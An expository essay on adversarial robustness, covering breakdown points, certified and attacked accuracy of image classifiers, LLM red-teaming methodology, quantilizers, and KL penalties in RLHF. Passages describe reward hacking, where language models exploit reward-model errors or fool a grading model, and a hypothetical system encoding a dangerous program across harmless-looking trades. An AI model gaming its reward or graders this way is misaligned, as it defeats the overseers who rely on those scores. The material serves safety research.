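An adversary who can replace one reading with any number can move the mean by any amount. A clerk who types 110 instead of 11 raises the mean from 10 to 21. The median stays at 10, because replacing one reading moves it by at most one place in the sorted list, and the neighbouring readings are also 10. With four replacements, the median still stays between 8 and 12, because five of the nine readings are genuine. With five replacements, the adversary controls a majority of the readings and can put the median anywhere. The breakdown point is therefore 1/9 for the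 mean and 5/9 for the median.

Now suppose that the adversary can't replace readings but can shift them by a total of 0.9. The mean can move by at most 0.1, a ninth of the total shift. But the adversary can move the median from 10 to 10.45 by raising two of the three 10s by 0.45 each. The sorted readings are then 8, 9, 9, 10, 10.45, 10.45, 11, 11, 12. The mean is more than four times as robust as the median against this adversary.

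A third adversary may shift each reading by up to 0.1. Its shifts can also total 0.9, but it can't concentrate them on the readings that affect the median most. It can move either estimate by at most 0.1.

| What the adversary may do | Largest change in the mean | Largest change in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 1 reading | Unlimited | 0 |
| Replace 2 or 3 readings | Unlimited | 1 |
| Replace 4 readings | Unlimited | 2 |
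| Replace 5 readings | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Shift readings by 0.9 in total | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Shift each reading by up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Statisticians often call the median robust and the mean not robust, but whether this is right depends on which errors are likely. It is right for typing mistakes and broken instruments, but wrong if every reading is genuine and a few have drifted slightly.

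The breakdown point also depends on counting only unlimited error as failure. If the median must instead stay within 1 of its original value, it tolerates three replacements, and if it must stay within 0.5, it tolerates one. An estimate that ignores the data and always equals 10 never breaks down, so a high breakdown point is useful only if the estimate is also accurate when the data are good.

### When a budget is not a number

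Some errors don't have a natural size, so *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) measures robustness by sets of behaviours. It adds extra behaviours to a model of how the environment normally behaves, and defines a system's robustness as the collection of the largest sets of extra behaviours under which the system stays safe. There can be more than one such set, because a system may tolerate either of two extra behaviours but not both together.

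The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that caused fatal overdoses. In normal use, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses "enter", waits for the display to show that the beam is ready, and presses "b" to fire. The safety requirement is that a component called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. In the model, both the Therac-25 and another machine, the Therac-20, meet this requirement as long as the nurse follows the procedure, so a conventional check would pass both.

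Meira-Góes and colleagues then compared what happens when the nurse departs from the procedure. The Therac-25 tolerates some deviations, such as pressing "enter" repeatedly, but strictly fewer than the Therac-20. Examining the difference exposed a critical software bug in the Therac-25. Once they fixed the bug in the model, the two machines were equally robust.

Unlike a single number, this measure shows an engineer which mistakes are dangerous. However, it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If each system tolerates a mistake that the other doesn't, neither is more robust. For example, the mean and the median can't be ranked when we consider replacements and shifts together.

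Performance may also be hard to reduce to one number, particularly when it changes over time. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, use the example of a drone in a gust of wind. They call its program *reliable* if the drone stays close to its intended path throughout, and *adaptable* if it returns to the path within a given time, however far the wind first carried it. A drone that strays ten metres and returns within five seconds may be adaptable but not reliable, which would be acceptable over an empty field but could cause a crash beside a building.

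### Bounds from attacks and proofs

So far we could calculate guaranteed performance exactly. A ring of six computers has only 15 pairs of machines to destroy, so we can check them all. But a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If an adversary may change each number by up to eight steps in either direction, it has as many as 17 options for each, and the number of possible altered pictures has about 3,780 digits. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in most practical cases, meaning that no known method solves every such problem efficiently. Researchers therefore estimate guaranteed performance from two directions.

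One way to estimate guaranteed performance is to attack the system and measure how well it performs. Guaranteed performance is the minimum over all allowed attacks, so the performance under any one attack is an upper bound on it. If we destroy two adjacent machines in the ring, the other four stay connected, so the guaranteed performance against two losses is at most 4. It is actually 2, because destroying two opposite machines splits the other four into two pairs.

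The other way is to prove that no perturbation in the set can push performance below some level, which gives a lower bound. A careless proof may give a bound too low to help much. For example, destroying two of the six computers leaves four working, so the largest connected group contains at least one machine. A better argument is that destroying two machines cuts the ring into at most two chains containing four machines in total, so one chain has at least two. Destroying opposite machines leaves a largest group of exactly two, so the upper and lower bounds meet and the answer is 2.

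*LiST* (2026), a paper on training robust classifiers, applies the same reasoning to accuracy:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The inequalities hold only if all three figures are for the same classifier and the same perturbation set. They reverse if one measures damage instead of performance, as Schwinn and colleagues do. In their paper, attacks therefore give the lower bound and certificates give the upper bound.

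A weak attack makes a system look more robust than it is, whereas a weak proof makes it look less robust. Overestimating robustness is usually the much worse mistake for someone deciding whether a system is safe to use. Some certificates, such as those from Lipschitz constants, hold for certain. Hu and colleagues distinguish these from the probabilistic guarantees of randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input.

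### Figures for image classifiers

The bounds are easy to compare for image classifiers because researchers have agreed on standard pictures and perturbation sets. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under a fixed collection of attacks called AutoAttack, and corrects the figure if someone finds an attack that lowers it further. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger pictures in 1,000 categories. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 means that the adversary may change each value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range.

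The first three rows below give the leading result on each benchmark. The CIFAR results come from copies of the leaderboard made in April 2026. The ImageNet result comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed 186 robust classifiers from the same leaderboard. The last row shows a classifier designed to make proofs easier.

| Benchmark and classifier | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
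|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading entry | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | None listed |
| CIFAR-100, leading entry | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | None listed |
| ImageNet, leading entry | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | None listed |
| CIFAR-10, verifiable classifier | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

These figures have changed little for some time. Bunzel notes that the newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 entry in first place.

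We know the verifiable classifier's true robust accuracy to within half a percentage point, but for the leading CIFAR-10 entry we know only that it is no higher than 73.71%. The verifiable classifier has the better proven performance, but few people would choose it for that reason alone, since it mislabels more than half of the unaltered pictures. The leading entry has survived tests that broke many other classifiers, which is good evidence, though not proof, that its true robust accuracy is well above 32%.

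Scores can be much higher with a different perturbation set. Bunzel also covers a CIFAR-10 ranking whose budget limits the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered pictures, calculated across all 3,072 values. The budget is 0.5, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1, and the leading classifier has a clean accuracy of 95.51% and an accuracy under attack of 87.28%. These scores don't show that it is more robust than the CIFAR-10 leader in the table, because the two budgets allow different changes. The table's budget allows an adversary to move every value by 8/255, which covers a distance of about 1.74, more than three times the budget of 0.5. The distance budget allows a change of half the range to a single value, which the table's budget forbids. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so a guarantee for one doesn't carry over to the other, just as the median's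 resistance to replacements doesn't protect it from small shifts.

Hu and colleagues, whose certificates also use Euclidean distance, report that their method has higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier ones. They also report that it keeps improving as the network grows to more than a billion parameters, whereas gains from earlier methods of this type levelled off quickly as networks grew.

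The height of the curve at 8/255 doesn't show how much accuracy a robust classifier loses on unperturbed pictures, known as clean accuracy. The leading robust entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has clean accuracy nearly six percentage points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifiers. It is only about one point below the ordinary classifier on the leaderboard, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. Most of the entries use adversarial training, which adds perturbed pictures to the training data. Bunzel compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture, where such figures existed, and found average losses in clean accuracy of between 4 and 14 points, depending on the benchmark. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how often anyone will tamper with the pictures.

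### Defences that failed under stronger tests

The field's history shows how unreliable an upper bound can be. Schwinn and colleagues recount that researchers proposed many defences for neural networks in the decade after the problem was discovered. They report that later evaluations found flaws in most of the heuristic defences, which came without proofs. These evaluations often used standard tests that already existed when the defence appeared. Many defences had made harmful perturbations harder to find but had not reduced the harm they caused.

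Some of this history is visible at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where four defences from 2019 and 2020 have accuracies of about 90% on clean inputs and between 0% and 1.35% under attack. Another defence, from 2020, scored 18.5% under the standard collection of attacks and 7.4% under a stronger test.

Corrections also change which classifier ranks first. A 2024 classifier made with a technique called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under the standard attacks, which would put it first, but a stronger test lowered its score to 73.10%, and it is now second. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records a similar fall for the same technique, from 44.78% to 42.25%, which again moved it out of first place. The ImageNet figure of 62.12% is also for a MeanSparse classifier and comes from the standard attacks alone, so it may well be too high.

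Evaluators look for signs of a faulty test. More computing time should never make an attack less successful. An adversary that may change a picture without limit can replace it with a different one, so accuracy should collapse. If the classifier still does well, the attack is faulty, and its results when only smaller changes are allowed can't be trusted either.

Schwinn and colleagues argued in early 2025 that research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, risked repeating this cycle under harder conditions. An image classifier's mistakes are at least clear, but people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Some tests also mix different questions, such as whether a model resists manipulation and whether its developers meant it to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and Schwinn and colleagues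 cite findings that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Researchers also have no agreed limit on how an adversary may alter a text, so they often leave the perturbation set open. Of the four specifications, only the system is reasonably clear, and it can change without notice when a company updates its model.

Both bounds are also weaker for language models. Certificates are harder to obtain because the models are large and the space of possible texts is complex. Automated attacks, at the time, found fewer failures than human testers did, and often failed even against models with no defences. Evaluators therefore couldn't check a test by confirming that an unlimited adversary always succeeds, and a low failure rate might only mean that the test was weak.

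Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with clearer measures. They suggest testing one type of harm at a time, using openly available models so that others can repeat the experiment, and maintaining shared leaderboards. A system can pass a set of narrow tests and still fail in ways that none of them covers, and they accept that broader assessments are needed too. But they doubt that researchers can tell whether a defence has improved anything without agreeing on what counts as breaking it.

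## How can a decision rule tolerate errors in its utility function?

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI found a way to limit the harm from errors in a proxy utility without knowing where the errors are. She started from behavior the designer already trusts to be fairly safe, such as what a human would do in the system's place. A human may occasionally do something that scores well on the proxy and turns out badly, but if this happened often or did great damage, the designer would not trust humans with the task.

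Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the trusted human would take action *a*. These probabilities make up the *base distribution*. The *hidden loss* *L*(*a*) is the amount by which the proxy utility *U*(*a*) overstates the true utility, so

true utility of *a* = *U*(*a*) − *L*(*a*).

The adversary chooses the hidden losses. It may put them on any actions it likes, but none can be negative, and their average under the base distribution can't exceed a budget *k*:

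the sum of *D*(*a*) × *L*(*a*) over all actions ≤ *k*.

With a budget of 1, the adversary could subtract 1 from the true utility of every action. It could instead subtract 1,000 from a single action that humans choose one time in a thousand, or a million from one that they choose one time in a million. The rarer an action is, the larger the loss the adversary can impose on it. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest proxy utility, even if humans almost never take that action, so it is vulnerable to these large losses.

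### Drawing from the top of the distribution

Taylor's alternative is the *quantilizer*. A *q*-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and draws an action at random from it. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer takes a random action from the best-scoring 10% of what a human might do. When *q* is 1, it imitates the human, and as *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions a human might take.

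MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, or settling for a good enough action. In one of its examples, a maximizer tasked with reducing cancer rates might do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is less likely to do this, because hardly any human would.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction by 1/*q*, except that an action on the boundary may get less, and it never takes the others. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that it takes action *a*, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Because hidden losses are never negative,

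expected hidden loss = the sum of *Q*(*a*) × *L*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × the sum of *D*(*a*) × *L*(*a*) ≤ *k*/*q*.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden loss of the human whose actions it samples, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The same bound applies to the probability of a disaster. If the human would cause one with probability one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would cause one with probability at most one in 100,000, however inaccurate the proxy is.

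No other rule can promise more. Take any rule, and let *t* be the largest factor by which it raises the probability of an action above the base distribution. The adversary can spend its whole budget on that action, by giving it a hidden loss of *k*/*D*(*a*), and the rule's expected hidden loss is then *t* × *k*. The adversary can't do more damage than this, for the same reason that it can't exceed *k*/*q* against the quantilizer. So

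guaranteed utility = expected proxy utility − *t* × *k*.

If the designer will accept a factor of at most 1/*q*, the rule that gets the most proxy utility gives the best-scoring action all the probability that the factor allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. This rule is a quantilizer. A rule that takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution has no guarantee, because the adversary can assign that action an unlimited loss without using any of its budget.

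### A thousand actions

Suppose that a system has 1,000 actions to choose from, all equally likely under the base distribution, with proxy utilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 100. The adversary's budget is 1. The proxy utilities in the top fraction *q* average 100.05 − 50*q*, so the guarantee is

100.05 − 50*q* − 1/*q*.

| Rule | Expected proxy utility | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed utility |
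|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (*q* = 1) | 50.05 | 1 | 49.05 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 75.05 | 2 | 73.05 |
| *q* = 0.14 | 93.05 | 7.14 | 85.91 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 95.05 | 10 | 85.05 |
| *q* = 0.02 | 99.05 | 50 | 49.05 |
| *q* = 0.01 | 99.55 | 100 | −0.45 |
| Maximizer (*q* = 0.001) | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The guarantee peaks at about 85.9, near *q* = 0.14. Moving from imitation to that point adds 43 to the expected proxy utility and about 6 to the largest expected hidden loss. Lowering *q* further to 0.01 adds only 6.5 to the expected proxy utility but about 93 to the largest expected hidden loss. The best *q* depends on *k*, which a designer can rarely measure.

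No rule can guarantee more than about 85.9, because the adversary can cut the true utility of each of the 141 best-scoring actions to about 85.91. These cuts total 1,000, an average of 1 across all the actions, which uses the adversary's whole budget. No action is then worth more than about 85.91, so even a rule that could use the hidden losses to choose its action would do no better than the quantilizer, which has no information about them.

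This works only because the adversary can't see which action the quantilizer will draw. If it could, it would put a loss of 1,000 on that action, and the best possible guarantee would be the maximizer's −900. Random choices in paging help only under the same condition. The weaker adversary, which can't see the draw, seems the right model for an accidental mistake in a utility function, since the mistake exists before the system draws.

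A simpler rule, which programmers often use with language models, is to draw *n* actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. An action can win only if it is among the *n* draws, so its probability rises by at most a factor of *n*. Taking the best of ten therefore has the same limit on hidden loss as a 0.1-quantilizer. But in the example its expected proxy utility is lower, at about 91, and it guarantees about 81.

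### When the proxy can also underrate an action

Taylor's adversary can only make actions worse than they look. Carey considered the case where some actions may also be better. He replaced the hidden loss with a *hidden reward*, which is true utility minus proxy utility and can be positive or negative. As before, the human's behaviour provides a limit: the average hidden reward under the base distribution must be at least −*k*. This is based on the idea that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still get it right in the demonstrations.

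If the hidden reward of an action can't exceed some number *c*, the best guarantee still comes from a quantilizer. For a given *q* it is

expected proxy utility − *k*/*q* − (1 − *q*) × *c*/*q*.

The last term arises because the adversary can now make the actions that the quantilizer ignores better than they look. This raises the average under the base distribution, which lets the adversary impose larger losses on the actions that the quantilizer takes. With *c* = 10 in the example above, the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee falls from 85.05 to −4.95. The best choice of *q* is then about 0.47, with a guarantee of about 63.

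Carey found a different result when the hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper one, so that an action may be at most *c* worse than it looks but any amount better. The best guarantee then comes from either pure maximizing or pure imitation. The adversary can make every action the quantilizer might take worse by the full *c*, and offset this by making an action it never takes much better. Spreading the choice over the top 10% therefore gives no protection, and the system may as well take the best-scoring action.

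If errors in the utility function can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only exact imitation of the human has any guarantee. Suppose a human chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and a system takes the first action 51% of the time. If the first action is a million units worse than it looks and the second is a million units better, the errors cancel out on average for the human, but the system loses an average of 20,000 units. The adversary can make this loss arbitrarily large by choosing larger errors.

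| Limit on hidden reward in the example | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 49.05 | 85.05 | −900 |
| At most 10 | 49.05 | −4.95 | −10,890 |
| At least −20 | 49.05 | 75.05 | 80 |
| At least −60 | 49.05 | 35.05 | 40 |
| No limit | 49.05 | None | None |

Which row applies depends on the task. For a system that drafts routine letters, it seems fair to assume that no letter is far better than it looks. The assumption is much less safe for a system that acts freely in the world for a long time, because the distant consequences of ordinary actions may be very good or very bad. A human's large hidden harms and benefits might then roughly cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. MIRI likewise reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

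### Three games with misleading scores

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer games in which the proxy differed from the true aim. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, and the true aim was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces forever and earns points.

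He collected 901 human demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. He made each quantilizer by training a neural network to copy the best-scoring fraction *q* of the demonstrations, with *q* ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared these networks with one that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximize the proxy score.

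The reinforcement learning agents all got high proxy scores and low true ones. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat them in every game, although the theory did not guarantee this in Mountain Car or Hopper.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than imitation, but those with a larger *q* were hardly better. In the other two games, the quantilizers were somewhat worse. The Video Pinball result is the most awkward, because that was the only game in which Taylor's theorem applied. The hidden reward there is never positive, since trapping the ball can only lower the true score. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the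 reinforcement learning agents but mostly not for imitation.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which gives a lower limit on what an exact quantilizer achieves and doesn't guarantee that every quantilizer beats imitation. Carey's networks were only approximate quantilizers, because they learned from a sample of human play and copied it imperfectly. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 games of Hopper but only 4 of Video Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. The experiments are small, with five training runs per setting, and they leave open whether quantilizers would beat imitation with better data.

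### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution. If humans are careless at the task, *k* is large and so is *k*/*q*. The quantilizer can only choose among actions humans might take, so if they are careful but unimaginative, its actions will be unimaginative too.

It isn't obvious how to obtain such a distribution. A designer could train a model to predict what a human would do, but the more predictable people are, the less a quantilizer can improve on them. Suppose that in some situation the human would do the usual thing 99% of the time. Even if every other action scores better, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise their total probability only from 1% to 10%, so it does the usual thing at least 90% of the time.

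A poor predictor causes the opposite problem. Because its predictions are uncertain, it might assign a probability of one in 10,000 to a harmful action that no human would ever take. A 0.001-quantilizer might then take that action one time in ten. The designer could avoid prediction by listing the possible actions and treating them as equally likely, but then the result would depend on how she writes the list. A plan listed in a hundred trivially different versions gets a hundred times the probability of a plan listed once.

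GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the idea, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair for its original purpose of controlling very powerful systems, but someone could quantilize over a language model's outputs today.

### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions. If it quantilizes each one separately, it can make each action up to 1/*q* times as likely, and so a particular sequence of *n* actions up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely. For a 0.1-quantilizer, this factor reaches a thousand after three decisions.

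Suppose a system buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as the base distribution, and can always foresee which choice is more profitable. If it quantilizes each trade with *q* = 0.5, it always makes the profitable choice, since that choice makes up half of the distribution. After 1,000 trades, it has followed a sequence that coin tosses would produce with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the adversary can hide an enormous loss in that sequence.

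The system could instead treat all 1,000 trades as a single action and quantilize over whole sequences. With *q* = 0.1, the expected hidden loss is then at most ten times that of coin tossing, which keeps the system safe. But the best tenth of random sequences get only about 528 of the 1,000 trades right on average, barely better than the 500 expected from coin tossing.

If we also assume that the total hidden loss is a sum of separate losses, each depending on one trade, then quantilizing every trade separately at most doubles the total. Taylor gave an example in which this assumption fails. Another computer happens to record each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the resulting file as a program. A system could choose its trades so that this program is dangerous, even though no single trade does any harm. The coin-tossing trader would essentially never write that program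 by accident. Taylor thought that separate quantilization was probably harmless in most cases, but she had no condition that would allow those cases and exclude this one.

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to finite Markov decision processes, a broader class of sequential problems. These have a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The designer replaces the base distribution with a *reference policy*, a trusted way of choosing actions. The adversary attaches a hidden penalty to each state, and its budget *k* limits the average penalty the reference policy incurs, with later visits counting for less.

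Kosoy showed that, for any policy,

guaranteed value = expected reward − *k* × the largest ratio, over all states, of the policy's visits to the reference policy's visits.

If the reference policy has a robot spend 1% of its time in the reactor room, and another policy has it spend 10% there, the ratio for that room is 10. The ratio depends on how often the robot ends up somewhere, so a long series of slightly unusual actions doesn't raise it unless they lead to unusual places. Kosoy called a policy with the best guarantee *quantilal*. She proved that such a policy always exists and that it needs no memory of the past if the importance of later states declines at a constant rate. She also found an algorithm that calculates it in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

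This solves the compounding problem if the penalties belong to states. The share-trading example meets this condition only if the contents of the file are part of the state. The method would then avoid the dangerous program because the reference policy hardly ever reaches a state that contains it. But a file of a million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and no algorithm could go through them all. Kosoy's results also require the designer to know in advance how the environment responds to each action, although she planned to extend them to systems that have to learn this.

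### Penalties on distance in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy utility, and the language model often learns to exploit its errors, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a widely adopted remedy, a penalty on the language model's distance from the *base model*, the version from before this stage of training. The base model serves as the base distribution.

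The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If *P*(*a*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *a*, it is

KL = the sum of *P*(*a*) × log(*P*(*a*)/*D*(*a*)) over all answers.

Training then aims to maximize the expected reward minus β × KL, where the developers choose the number β. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy by this standard makes *P*(*a*) proportional to

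*D*(*a*) × exp(*U*(*a*)/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under the KL penalty, a higher reward always means a larger increase in probability, whereas a quantilizer raises the probability of every answer above its threshold by the same factor. In the earlier example with a thousand actions, a KL penalty with β = 5 gives the same expected proxy utility as a 0.1-quantilizer.

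| Rule | Expected proxy utility | KL divergence | Largest increase in probability | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95.05 | 2.30 | 10 times | 85.05 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 95.05 | 2.00 | 19.8 times | 75.25 |

The KL penalty keeps the system closer to the base distribution, as measured by KL divergence, but its worst case is worse because KL divergence averages over all actions, while the adversary can exploit a single one.

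Some methods that look similar have no useful guarantee. Carey points out that a system may give each action one score for high proxy utility and another for resembling the demonstrations, then always take the action with the highest total. In the example, every action is equally likely, so the second score makes no difference and the system behaves like the maximizer. With a continuous range of actions, its losses have no limit.

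In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found conditions under which a KL penalty fails completely. They wrote the proxy as the true utility plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if, under the base model, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as its size increases, and *light-tailed* otherwise. They proved that with a heavy-tailed error, a policy can have arbitrarily high expected proxy utility while staying arbitrarily close to the base model.

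Suppose, for example, that the probability of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², so that errors above a million occur once in 10¹² answers. A policy that copies the base model but gives an answer with an error that large once in 10,000 times raises its expected proxy utility by at least 100. Its KL divergence is less than 0.002, over a thousand times smaller than the 0.1-quantilizer's. If the policy instead produces errors above a billion once in ten million times, it gets the same gain with a KL divergence below 0.000003. The policy matches the base model on nearly all its answers, so its true utility is about the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the proof shows only that the extra optimization achieves nothing, not whether the rare answers are harmful.

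A quantilizer can't follow this strategy. With *q* = 0.1, it could raise the probability of those answers from 1 in 10¹² to at most 1 in 10¹¹. But Kwa and colleagues also studied a system that draws at random from everything above a threshold score. Raising the threshold amounts to shrinking a quantilizer's *q*. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true utility falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors, so they carry no information about quality. The limit on hidden loss still holds at any given *q*, but at a high enough threshold the quantilizer takes on that risk for almost no gain in expected true utility.

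If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and there is no upper limit to how good an answer can be, the expected true utility grows without limit as the developers relax the KL penalty. Without independence, this result can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes light-tailed errors about mediocre ones. The errors are large enough that nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers, so harder optimization ends up selecting them.

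They then tested which case applied to two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 chatbot answers with one of them. Most sets of scores roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails, but one was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings didn't change this result. Using the best string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of over 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible strings, so this is only moderate evidence that the tails are light.

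Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that true performance falls if training moves a model too far from its base, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that answers that exploit the reward model tend to be bad in other ways. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

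Reward models that look harmless on ordinary text may still have heavy tails under attack. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which exploiting a reward model itself produced heavy-tailed rewards. With a KL penalty, performance on a separate "gold" reward, which stood in for true utility, rose sharply and then collapsed. The experiment also included penalties based on *Rényi divergence*, a family of distances with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to the largest increases in probability. With orders from 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. At infinite order, Rényi divergence depends only on the largest increase, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits. The result is what one would expect from Taylor's theorem, though the experiment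 covers only one kind of attack.

Developers can also try to reduce the errors that training encounters instead of limiting how far the model moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model make little difference to its reward. It gives evidence that reward models tend to be more accurate there, but no limit on the hidden loss like the quantilizer's *k*/*q*. The method did better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, including mathematics problems where models had learned to fool the language model that marked their answers.

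Distance penalties depend on the base distribution as much as quantilizers do, and a base model is only a prediction of what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the base model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy, a KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. Systems at the time were too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the result could matter in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about whether the trusted person would take an action counts against that action.

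## How do arguments about rational belief use adversaries?

Quantilizers and distance penalties guard against errors in an agent's goal, but its beliefs can be wrong too. Philosophers have long tested beliefs against an imagined adversary, usually a bookmaker who knows what odds a person considers fair and tries to win money from her.

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. She would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bookmaker sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one pays, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her probabilities added up to 90% instead, he would buy both tickets from her for 90 cents, and she would again lose 10 cents.

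A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to support standard probability theory, because a bookmaker can make one against exactly those people whose probabilities break its laws. As a robustness property, this requires that every set of bets at a person's prices has at least one outcome in which she doesn't lose. This property is quite weak. Someone who is 99% sure of a dry day and 1% sure of rain satisfies it, but a bookmaker with a better forecast could still win a lot of her money.

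A *money pump* does the same for preferences. Suppose a man prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one he prefers. Starting with an apple, he swaps it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. He is back to an apple but has lost three cents, and a thousand rounds would cost him $30. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory excludes circular preferences, and the money pump is a popular argument for doing so.

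### Is this worst-case reasoning?

Demski read both arguments as robustness requirements, and so as a sign that Bayesians rely on worst-case reasoning too. One commenter on his essay replied that the Bayesian position rejects such reasoning completely. On this view, the money pump is only a vivid way to suggest the real argument, which is that circular preferences are wasteful whenever someone acts on them. Suppose the man will be offered one of the three pairs of fruits, each equally likely, and a coin toss will decide which fruit he gets unless he pays a cent to choose. He pays, and so he gets an apple, a banana or a cherry with a probability of one third each, the same probabilities the coin would have given him for free. He could escape the money pump by refusing any trade that returns him to his starting point, but he would still have paid for the earlier swaps.

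The dispute depends on what counts as worst-case reasoning. Choosing an action for its guaranteed performance usually means doing worse in likely cases to do better in an unlikely one. Giving up circular preferences requires no such tradeoff, since it never costs anything and sometimes saves money. However, Demski had defined an adversarial assumption as just a "for all" requirement, and the commenter's argument is also a claim about all cases.

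The commenter is right that the two arguments don't commit Bayesians to judging actions by their worst case, even though they have the same logical form as a robustness property. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely and pays 55 cents for the first ticket may lose the whole 55 cents, but neither argument gives her a reason not to buy it.

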